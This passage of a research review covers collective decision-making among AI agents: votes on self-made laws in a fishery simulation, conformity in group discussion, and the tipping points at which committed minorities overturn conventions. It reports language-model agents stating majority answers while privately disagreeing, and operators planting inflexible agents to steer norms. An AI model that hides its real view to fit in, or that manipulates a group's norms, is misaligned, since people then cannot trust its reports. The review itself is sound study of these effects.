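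The design addresses several of the problems above. Agents rank all the options, and if one option beats each of the others, it wins, so the order of votes matters less. Each agent also has a traceable link to a responsible human. In the building, this link would show that one operator had started three copies, but the agents would still need a rule giving each owner a single vote.

Ruan and Zhang claim that under this architecture "unconstitutional legislation is impossible, not merely punishable", because the system checks each proposal before it takes effect. That guarantee is only as reliable as the checks, and a norm can satisfy every formal limit and still harm the agents that voted against it. Their broader hypothesis is that if each agent is accountable to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the agents' collective behaviour will match human intentions. The paper sets out a pre-registered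 experiment to test this, with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a limited pool of resources. Among other evidence, they cite Ostrom's experiments with people, in which groups achieved 37 percent of the possible gains from a shared resource without communication, and 97 to 100 percent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. Those results make self-made rules look promising, but they don't test the separation of powers among agents.

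The thesis also leaves a gap in its protection of minorities. Even if the building's agents represented ten reasonable tenants perfectly and were fully accountable to them, the vote would still be six to four on each norm. The four would be safe only on matters that the humans had protected in the foundational contracts, and the tenants would have to agree on those protections before the agents could vote on anything.

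## What do language-model agents do when they vote on their own rules?

The agents in the building have fixed values, so anyone who knows those values can predict their votes. Language-model agents are less predictable because each one reads a description of its situation before writing out a decision, and the wording of that description can change its vote. Ruan and Zhang have not yet reported results for AgentCity, but other researchers have let language-model agents propose rules, vote on them and live with the consequences.

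### A fishery that makes its own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish per round and can save any surplus. An agent that runs short with no savings starves and leaves the game for good.

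A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish per round indefinitely, because the 50 left behind double to 100. Five agents need only 35 per round. In two harsher versions, the capacity falls to 65 or 56 during the first few rounds. At 65, all five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. At 56, the lake supplies 28 fish per round, enough for only four agents.

After each harvest, the agents talk and may each propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, fine members, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. Software tests the law on a copy of the lake. The ballot then shows a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would remove. If a majority votes yes, the law takes effect and runs every round.

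Rehm ran each version 40 times with these laws and 40 times without, using eight models from four companies. One model played all five agents in each run. A community counted as surviving intact if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if it removed a member by law.

| Version | Sustainable catch per round at the end | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
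| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the benefit is uncertain. In a single test, a gap as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 percent. When fish were scarce, self-rule had no clear benefit.

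### Why bills to remove a member failed

Under fatal scarcity, removing one agent early would have let the other four live off the lake. The agents often proposed laws that removed members, but hardly ever passed them:

| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
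| Removal, with nobody named on the ballot | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The last row covers laws that remove members only under some condition, such as very low fish stocks. If the condition does not hold on the day of the vote, the list of effects shows no removal.

Self-interest explains part of the failure. Agents wrote nearly all of these laws in general terms and learned whom a law would affect only when the software tested it. In the versions without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal bills 66 percent of the time when the test named only others, and 19 percent of the time when it named them. Many bills would also have removed too many members at once. Of the 118 bills under fatal scarcity that named victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents. A bill to remove three of five members cannot pass if all three vote against it, so majority rule protected them. It does not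 protect a single victim, because three of the other four can pass the bill.

Yet the agents that stood to benefit voted for such bills only 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the agents on the list. Under fatal scarcity, only one bill to remove two or more members passed. It removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That community was the only one of the 40 to survive intact.

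Each of two changes raised intact survival under fatal scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, or eleven of 40 runs. In one, the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting, and all eleven successful communities removed members. In the other, the community started with a treasury of 100 units, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members by sharing it out. Spare resources therefore let a group avoid most of the conflict over who should lose. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival only to 15 percent, even though that agent enacted every removal bill. It also enacted fewer laws overall than the voting groups.

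### When voters approve a removal

Laws that named nobody passed more often, but they may also have been better laws. To check, Rehm took one law from a run and put altered versions of it to a vote 2,382 times. The law limits catches when fish are scarce and removes any agent whose last catch and savings do not cover its needs. Changing one number determines whether the law removes an agent at once, in which case the ballot names the victim, or only in a later crisis.

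Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3 percent of the time and the deferred one 54.7 percent of the time. A harmless version, which raised the same agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent, got 60 percent approval when immediate and 63 percent when deferred. Support for removal was 52 percentage points lower than support for the harmless version when the change was immediate, but only 8 points lower when it was deferred.

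Voters had noticed the removal. They mentioned it when explaining their votes in two thirds of the deferred cases where they saw the usual summary, and even more often when Rehm showed them the full program instead. With the full program, approval fell to 4 percent for immediate removal and 35 percent for deferred removal, so the gap remained.

A deferred removal differs from an immediate one both in its timing and in leaving the victim unnamed. A follow-up varied the two separately:

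| Ballot | Approval when a peer is the victim | Approval when the voter is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, unnamed | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Immediate, named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Deferred, unnamed | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Deferred, named | 50.6% | 15.3% |

Timing affected support more than naming the agent to be removed did. Naming cut an agent's support for its own deferred removal by 38.6 percentage points, but it cut support for a peer's removal by only 5.5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

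This is a problem for a minority that hopes the majority will object once it sees who gets hurt. A warning on the ballot alerts the minority, but the minority may not have enough votes to block the norm. In the building, the six might refuse to expel the four today, yet agree to a norm that expels any agent that withholds access records after the next break-in. That norm would remove the same four. Testing conditional norms against the situations they are written for, and listing the agents they would affect, would at least give the four time to object.

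The reluctance to remove a named peer was not constant either. In another test, Rehm used a simpler law that removes one named agent and does nothing else. Voters approved it for a peer half the time. Rehm then added short notes to the instructions, and collected 5,760 votes in all:

| Note added | Approval of a peer's removal | Approval of the voter's own removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
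| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| Removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a warning | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Sacrifice for the community is a virtue | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

Requiring due process protected peers better than telling voters that those peers would die. The proposed law met none of the requirement's conditions, so voters who rejected the law may simply have been following a rule, though that is how a procedural right is supposed to work. This result suggests that a written rule about expulsion would protect a minority of such agents better than an appeal to the majority's sympathy.

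Under fatal scarcity, agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 percent with the self-interest note to 91 percent with the note on sacrifice. The sacrifice note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it tested more than a change of values. With every note, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots, so their stated concern does little to predict how they will vote.

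### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared constitutions, or sets of rules, that agents vote for with ones that an outside program finds for them. Six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games. Every ten turns, a program eliminated the agent that did worst. In the voting condition, the agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and those with majority support became binding. In the "evolution" condition, a search guided by a language model tested and revised sets of rules beforehand, and the agents had to play by the best set it found. A third group played without a constitution.

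In one public goods game, each agent gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and splits it equally among the surviving agents. With m = 1.5 and six agents, each token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, and the contributor gets back only 0.25. The group gains if everybody contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its own tokens. Agents can also spend one token to take three from another agent as a punishment.

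The evolved rules required agents to contribute everything and to punish those who did not. They scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for the voted rules, on a measure that rewards productivity and survival and penalizes harm. Because of the eliminations, the highest possible score was about 0.6. Evolved rules also scored 0.139 higher in a game of gathering resources on a grid. In a trading game, no condition did significantly better than another.

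The researchers then changed the multiplier and kept the evolved rules as they were:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, each token put into the pool becomes three quarters of a token, so contributing makes the group poorer. The evolved rules still required contributions, and went from best to worst. The voting agents could see the new multiplier and proposed rules to suit it.

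In thirty voting runs across the three games, no agent proposed a rule under which members pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. This may be too strong, because one voted rule they cite is a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little. The agents may also have failed to discover punishment because they had only a few rounds of amendments, while the search could test many sets of rules and keep what worked. Rehm's agents kept proposing a much harsher sanction and then voting it down.

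Weak enforcement could help a minority. Many of the rules the agents adopted stated aims, such as sharing resources fairly, and relied on agents to comply. An agent that loses a vote on such a rule can often carry on much as before. This doesn't help the privacy-first agents, because the cameras record them whether or not they comply.

### Coalitions without lasting values

Persistent minorities depend on stable blocs, and the blocs in *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) were not stable. The simulation is based on Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is part of play. The agents read a short legal problem about artificial intelligence, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Each agent then proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one proposal, possibly its own. This repeats for five rounds. The agent whose proposal wins gets ten points, and every agent gets five if the round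 is undecided.

Ten open models took part, either all together in mixed groups, for 120 rounds in total, or as five copies of one model in same-model groups. Models voted for their own proposals much less often in the mixed groups, between 3 and 44 percent of the time. In same-model groups, Llama 2 did so 87 percent of the time and Qwen 3 74 percent.

Group size explains a little of this, since an agent voting at random would pick its own proposal one time in five in the smaller groups and one time in ten in the larger ones. The scoring also rewarded deadlock, though agents in the mixed groups had the same incentive and mostly didn't act on it. If all five copies vote for themselves, each earns five points, while a decided round gives ten to one agent and none to the rest.

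Agents in mixed groups changed their vote from one round to the next 72 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent in same-model groups. The rates of moving into or out of the winning coalition were similar, at 39 percent of rounds in mixed groups and 36 percent in same-model groups. Agents in same-model groups were more likely to trade favours, returning a vote to an agent that had supported them in the previous round 45 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in mixed groups. Here too, though, a match by chance is more likely in the smaller group.

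Some models still lost nearly every time. Of the 90 rounds with a winner, DeepSeek-R1's proposals won 21 and Llama 2's won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. An equal split would have given each model nine. These losses differ from those of the four privacy-first agents because Hota and Jokinen gave their agents no ideologies to defend. A model whose own proposal fails can vote for another that it rates just as highly.

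Mixed groups appealed to consent or autonomy in 10 to 15 percent of their reasons for proposals, while same-model groups almost never did. Language models classified the reasons, and people checked a tenth of the classifications. If every agent runs on the same model, an argument for privacy may therefore never come up unless someone instructs an agent to make it.

### Does a dissenter keep its position until the vote?

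Agents usually talk before they vote. If dissenters give way during the discussion, the vote will undercount them. Language-model agents often give way, though the rate varies widely between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to their peers was 8 percent for a small Qwen model, 25 percent for Gemma, 39 percent for a larger Qwen model and 90 percent for Llama. Llama had a different prompt format, so its figure is not strictly comparable.

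The initial majority and the size of the group also matter. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97 percent of the time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that going from three agents to seven raised the rate at which the group overrode a correct minority answer from 11.4 to 17.7 percent. Rescues, in which the initial majority was wrong, a minority was right and the final answer was correct, fell from 7.9 to 2.5 percent. If overrides had risen only because a larger group is more likely to contain a lone correct agent, rescues should have become more common too.

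Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked at what happens to dissent during the discussion. They gave nine models problems in which each agent held only some of the clues. In every round they recorded the answer an agent stated to the group, and separately asked for an answer that no other agent would see. From these they estimated three rates:

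- c, the withholding rate: how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, the internalisation rate: how often such an agent's private answer then matches the majority's too.
- γ, the net correction rate: how much more often agents that encounter dissent move to the correct answer than away from it.

In their model, a small correct minority grows when voiced dissent wins over more agents than conformity takes away, that is, when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. This gives a critical withholding rate:

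c* = γ/(γ + a)

With the illustrative values a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is about 0.55. A minority that withholds its view less often than that can win the group over, while one that withholds it more often dies out.

In the experiments, the further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion improved accuracy, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of problems. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering withheld less, but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. Discussion was more useful when their reasoning was switched off.

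The formula depends on these problems having correct answers, because γ measures movement towards the truth. When agents disagree about values, nothing guarantees this movement. If dissent moves agents equally often in both directions, γ and the critical rate are both zero. A small minority then shrinks to a fraction 1 − ca of its size in each round if there is any withholding and any internalisation. With both rates at 0.5, less than a quarter of it would remain after five rounds. This extends the model beyond what Mansuri and colleagues tested, but it gives a reason for agents to record their votes before they talk.

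Conformity can also hide what the majority thinks. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the instructions gave 80 percent of the agents in each group a private objection to a policy, along with a false impression of what the others thought. These agents conformed 55 to 65 percent of the time, whatever the size of the group. The instructions also told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the result shows that agents can follow such an instruction, not how often they would conform without one. Still, developers often tell agents to be cooperative, and a public vote among such agents could record support that does not exist.

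### Discussion and the acceptance of harm

Discussion can change a group's judgement even when its members start out alike. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm someone to benefit a larger number of people. Each model first answered alone. Copies of the same model then discussed the case in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement, and rated it.

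In dilemmas about directly harming someone, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than single models did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. All six models showed this shift, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Human groups show a similar shift, which one study attributes to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some actions with worse overall outcomes.

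This result is worrying for a minority that is harmed for other agents' benefit, because one might have hoped that discussion would make the group more careful. But the person harmed in these dilemmas is never a member of the group, and cannot object or vote. In Rehm's fishery, where any voter could be the next victim, most groups refused to remove named members even when refusing doomed the group. Keshmirian and colleagues also did not test groups whose members begin with opposing moral views, so nobody knows whether a committed dissenter would slow the shift or join it.

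### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to give a fixed minority of language-model agents lasting values of its own and measure how often it loses under different voting rules. Rehm's five agents all ran on the same model and needed the same fish, so their circumstances, not their values, decided who was in the minority. Rehm notes that other voting thresholds were not tested, and leaves agents "with different ideals" to later work. The agents of Niranjani and colleagues had no opposing values either, and those in *NomicLaw* started with none. Each of the three studies used only one method of counting votes.

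Two other designs come closer. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a game in which five agents vote by majority in each of eight periods on a minimum contribution and how severe punishments should be. It records which agents vote together, so it could detect a persistent minority, but it has only one voting rule and gives all agents the same payoffs. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three representatives each try to get the most for their own constituency. One of them makes a final offer and all three vote on it. GPT-4.1 played 18 such games under both majority rule and unanimity. This design has opposed interests and two voting rules, but each game ends with a single offer, so it cannot show whether the same side keeps losing.

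The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Ten agents could receive the building's six-four split of values and vote on a long series of norms, first under majority rule and then under Phragmén's rule, a veto core and random dictatorship. Counting each side's wins would be easier than making sure the agents kept their original values, since a single note moved Rehm's voters far and Mansuri and colleagues often found agents adopting the majority's answer. An experimenter would have to ask each agent privately after every vote what it favours, because minority agents who had been persuaded to change their values would otherwise appear to be winning more often.

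## What happens to minority norms when agents imitate instead of voting?

Agents can also come to share a norm without a vote, if each one adjusts its behaviour to the agents it meets. Researchers call this norm emergence, and many treat a norm as established once 90 percent of the agents follow it. The process suits norms that are useful mainly because everyone follows the same one, such as driving on the left.

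A single decision about the corridor cameras binds all ten agents, so the cameras don't fit this description. But suppose the agents also send one another records of who is in the building, and an exchange succeeds only if both agents use the same format. The six safety-first agents include names in their records, and the four privacy-first agents leave them out. Each agent can choose its own format but has a reason to use the same one as its partners.

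### Majorities among neighbours

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies*, combined imitation with majority voting. An agent's neighbours are the agents it deals with directly. In every round, each agent goes through four steps:

1. For each neighbour, it picks the action that has worked best with that neighbour so far, with occasional random choices so that it keeps exploring.
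2. It counts these picks and selects the most common one.
3. It plays that action with all its neighbours, earning 1 for each match and losing 1 for each mismatch.
4. It updates what it has learned about each neighbour.

The "votes" in the second step are the agent's own best responses, so the neighbours do not vote. Once agents have learned what their neighbours usually do, they in effect follow the local majority.

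If all ten agents in the building interact with one another, each privacy-first agent sees six others that include names and three that don't, so it starts including them. Each safety-first agent sees five that include names and four that don't, so it keeps including them. After one round, all ten include names. The four privacy-first agents still value privacy, but their behaviour no longer shows it, whereas a vote would at least have recorded their four objections.

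The minority norm can survive if the four privacy-first agents deal mainly with each other. Suppose each has the other three and two safety-first agents as neighbours. It then sees three records without names for every two with names, so it keeps leaving names out. The safety-first agents all deal with one another and mostly see records with names, so they keep including names. Exchanges between the two groups therefore keep failing.

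Such a cluster can collapse quickly. If one of the four agents gains two more safety-first neighbours, four of its seven neighbours now include names, so it switches. Each of its former allies then has three neighbours that include names and two that don't, so they switch in the next round.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on 100 agents choosing which side of the road to drive on, with about twelve neighbours each. In all 1,000 runs, at least 90 percent of the agents ended up on the same side. This took 7 rounds, compared with 33 when each agent learned from one random neighbour at a time. The average reward of 0.99 implies that about 99.5 percent of interactions matched, so hardly any agents still chose the other side. Agreement took longer when agents had more actions to choose from, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a greater variety of local norms.

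This was an easy case, however, because most links in the network were random, which left few tight clusters where a minority norm could survive. The agents also had no reason to prefer either side of the road, and left and right won almost equally often, so no agent lost anything by switching.

### Minority norms that survive in clusters

Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011), in *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence*, object to the 90 percent criterion because it can hide a lasting minority. A population of 100 agents meets it even if ten of them permanently follow a different norm. They study what happens to the agents that have not adopted the majority norm, including in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few.

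About 99 percent of the generated scale-free networks had not reached full agreement after a million time steps. The agents that kept a minority norm were often in small structures that reinforced it. In one such structure, the "claw", a central agent has a single link to the rest of the network and several neighbours that interact only with it. If three such neighbours share its norm, the central agent sees three agents that follow the norm and one that doesn't, while each of the three sees only the central agent. Four privacy-first agents in these positions could keep leaving names out indefinitely. In regular networks, where every agent has the same number of links, minority norms slowed agreement but did not last.

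Villatoro and colleagues treat these surviving norms as a defect and give agents ways to remove them. One is rewiring, in which an agent replaces a neighbour after too many failed interactions. When agents in scale-free networks found replacements through a neighbour's recommendation, the networks broke into more separate pieces. Agents then matched their partners more often, partly because they no longer dealt with those that disagreed.

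Language-model agents seem to behave similarly. According to *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that discussed political issues and chose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters. When the researchers imposed a random or fixed network instead, one camp's opinions came to dominate. A minority can therefore protect its norm by choosing its contacts, but this divides the population. The four privacy-first agents could do this only if they did not need to exchange records with the other six.

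### How a small group converts a large one

Imitation can also favour a committed minority, whose members keep to their norm whatever the others do. Other agents adjust, so each failed interaction with a committed agent can move them towards the minority's norm.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the committed group matters. Suppose a large population meets in random pairs, and each uncommitted agent copies whatever most of its last five partners did. At first only the committed agents follow the new norm. If they make up 25 percent of the population, about 10 percent of the others will by chance meet at least three of them in five meetings and switch. That raises the new norm's share to 33 percent, which makes further switches more likely. With each further five meetings per agent, the share rises to 40, 49, 61, 78 and 94 percent, and then to almost 100 percent.

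With a committed group of 10 percent, the new norm stops spreading once about 11 percent of the population follows it. The tipping point under this rule is a committed group of between 16 and 17 percent. Tipping points vary with the imitation rule and range from 10 to 40 percent across theoretical models.

The usual test is the naming game, in which two players each choose a name for something and succeed if they choose the same one. Partners change from round to round, and players are not rewarded for agreement across the whole group. In a 2018 experiment of this kind with people, Centola and colleagues waited until a group had settled on a convention, then had a committed minority promote an alternative in every interaction. The results supported a threshold of about 25 percent of the group, above which the minority could overturn the convention. Estimates from outside the laboratory range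 from 0.3 percent for some changes in language and behaviour to between 30 and 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

### Populations of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with 24 copies of a language model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Each agent picked one of ten letters and could see the results of its last five interactions. Its instructions did not mention the larger population. The agents developed a shared convention with every model, and did so within about 15 rounds with all but the oldest.

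Populations favoured certain names even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with two names, agents without memory picked each about equally often. After a success they almost always repeated the name, and after a failure they almost always switched. A bias appeared by the third interaction, once agents had both successes and failures to interpret. In one pair of mirror-image histories, agents chose M 85 percent of the time in the first but Q only 45 percent in the second. Differences like this accumulated until the population usually settled on the favoured name, which Ashery and colleagues call the "strong" convention.

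This is a problem for anyone who expects imitation to be neutral between norms. A designer can check in advance whether a voting rule meets May's neutrality condition, but a bias that appears only after agents interact is harder to find because testing one agent at a time would miss it.

The researchers then filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name and introduced agents committed to the other. The committed group converted the whole population if it exceeded a critical size; otherwise, the population settled into a mixture of the two names. Overturning the strong convention took a larger group than the weak one did.

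The critical size also depended heavily on the model, ranging from 2 to 67 percent, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). Where it was 67 percent, even a committed majority of 60 percent would have failed to convert the rest.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports similar variation in another set of models:

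| What happened to the convention | Number of models |
|---|---|
| A committed group of 20% overturned it | 2 |
| Only a group of 30% or more overturned it | 5 |
| No group of any size tested overturned it | 2 |
| No convention formed in the first place | 2 |

In one run from that work, six committed agents among 24 converted all the others within 162 interactions. But the benchmark also casts doubt on how much some of these populations were negotiating. In five models, all of the first twenty interactions matched on the same name, although random choices from ten names would match only one time in ten. Copies of one model can agree before any of them has imitated another because they start with the same preference.

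These results come from particular models under particular instructions, and none of them gives a threshold that a designer could rely on for other agents. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with language-model agents "an emerging but still unreliable methodology" because the agents can behave inconsistently.

### Connections and opinions

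In the experiments with 24 agents, any agent could meet any other, whereas Passaro and colleagues studied populations in which agents interact only with their neighbours. They simulated thousands of agents with little compute by using tables of how likely each of four language models was to choose each word after each possible history. They then placed 10,000 such agents on different networks and looked for the smallest committed group that overturned a convention in at least half of 200 runs.

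On the network with the most unequal connections, the median critical size was 16 percent when the committed agents were placed at random, 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 percent when they held the least connected ones. This order was the same for every model and condition. For most models, populations on networks were easier to convert than populations in which any two agents could meet, so tests without a network may make a convention look more secure than it is.

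The network occasionally changed which norm emerged even without committed agents. In one case, GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" rather than "he" when all agents could meet, but settled on "he" 95 percent of the time when each agent could meet only four neighbours. The agents followed the same table of probabilities both times.

What happens to a minority norm also depends on how agents weigh what others do against what others think. Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, model agents that each have an action and an opinion. The action is one of two choices, and the opinion can lie anywhere between full support for one and full support for the other. An agent is more likely to switch when its neighbours act differently, when their opinions differ, or both. Let λ be the weight an agent gives to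 others' actions and β the weight it gives to their opinions, each relative to its wish to act in line with its own opinion.

If everyone interacts with everyone and λ and β are both 1, the formula gives a critical size of about 41 percent. If λ is 0.5 and β is 4, it falls to about 22 percent. When agents mostly follow actions, it approaches 50 percent. Opinions help the minority because they can change gradually. An agent's opinion may shift partway towards the minority's before its behaviour changes, and that opinion then influences others.

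### Why a reversal isn't fair treatment

A committed minority that succeeds sets the norm for everyone, just as the majority did before. When six agents convert the other eighteen, for example, a quarter of the population decides for all 24. A proportional rule would instead give those six a quarter of the decisions.

Success also doesn't depend on how much is at stake for either side. Suppose the four privacy-first agents never include names, while each safety-first agent copies most of its last five partners, drawn at random from the other nine agents. A safety-first agent then has about a 40 percent chance of having met mostly privacy-first agents and switching. Each switch makes the next more likely, and the four never switch, so all ten eventually leave names out. If instead the six never switch and the four imitate, all ten eventually include names, and if neither group ever switches,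 both norms persist.

The outcome therefore depends on which agents are willing to adjust. An agent that gives way when most of its partners disagree will lose its norm to one that never gives way, even if the first has the better case or more to lose. The outcome also depends on how many others each agent samples. If each safety-first agent had looked at all nine others, it would have seen five that include names and four that don't, and would have kept its norm.

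Imitation also gives operators a reason to build inflexible agents and put them in well-connected positions. The journal version of the earlier work on local majorities, *Collective learning for the emergence of social norms in networked multiagent systems* (2014), already tested the influence of agents that don't learn, among other factors, and presents its results as relevant to manipulating and controlling norms. Raineri and colleagues discuss using committed minorities to spread mask-wearing in a pandemic, but acknowledge that a malign group could use the same method to promote a harmful norm.

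Committed minorities may also find it harder to win real conflicts of values than naming games. The names in a naming game are arbitrary, so a player gives up nothing by adopting a new one. A safety-first agent that leaves names out matches more of its partners but gives up something it values, so it would presumably hold out longer. None of the naming-game experiments measures how much longer.

### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

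Agents that learn from existing behaviour can pick up unfair norms along with useful ones. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, argue that common behaviour isn't necessarily right. They class majority voting between neighbours as a method that aims at the good of society as a whole, and warn that pursuing this aim alone can sacrifice a minority. Their alternative, RAWL·E, builds the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off first, into the rewards each agent learns from.

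After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after. Its reward then changes as follows:

- +0.4 if the worst-off agent's well-being rose.
- −0.4 if the agent could have raised it but chose another action.
- 0 otherwise.

The agent adds this to its ordinary rewards, such as those for finding or eating food. An agent may therefore help others because helping increases its total reward, even if no one has written a norm telling it to.

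Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that gather berries on a grid. Agents lose health over time, regain it by eating berries, and can throw berries to each other. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its current health and the berries it carries. In the "capabilities" scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

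They ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each type of society. The comparison agents also earned a reward for throwing berries, but had no reward tied to the worst-off agent. To offset this extra source of reward, RAWL·E agents earned less for finding and eating berries. The averages were:

| Measure | Capabilities: comparison | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotments: comparison | Allotments: RAWL·E |
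|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 is equal) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |

The worst-off agent's well-being rose by about a third in the first scenario and by half in the second, and total well-being rose too. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the RAWL·E societies survived only slightly longer.

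RAWL·E agents also developed broader norms for sharing, such as throwing a berry when they had high health, a medium supply of berries and a neighbour with low well-being. A behaviour counted as a norm when at least 90 percent of the agents had adopted it. With four agents, that meant all four, so the experiment could not record a minority norm.

The agents had no conflicting values either. All four wanted berries, and one fared worst because of its height or plot. In the building, the agent with the lowest well-being might be a safety-first one with a faulty sensor or too little computing time. A RAWL·E reward would encourage the others to help that agent, but the four privacy-first agents could still lose on every norm.

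To protect the four, a designer would have to define well-being as the satisfaction of an agent's values. Then, if the six had won every norm so far, the four would be the worst-off agents, and conceding a norm to them would earn the reward. But satisfaction is harder for other agents to observe than health or berries, and agents that reported their own satisfaction would have a reason to understate it.
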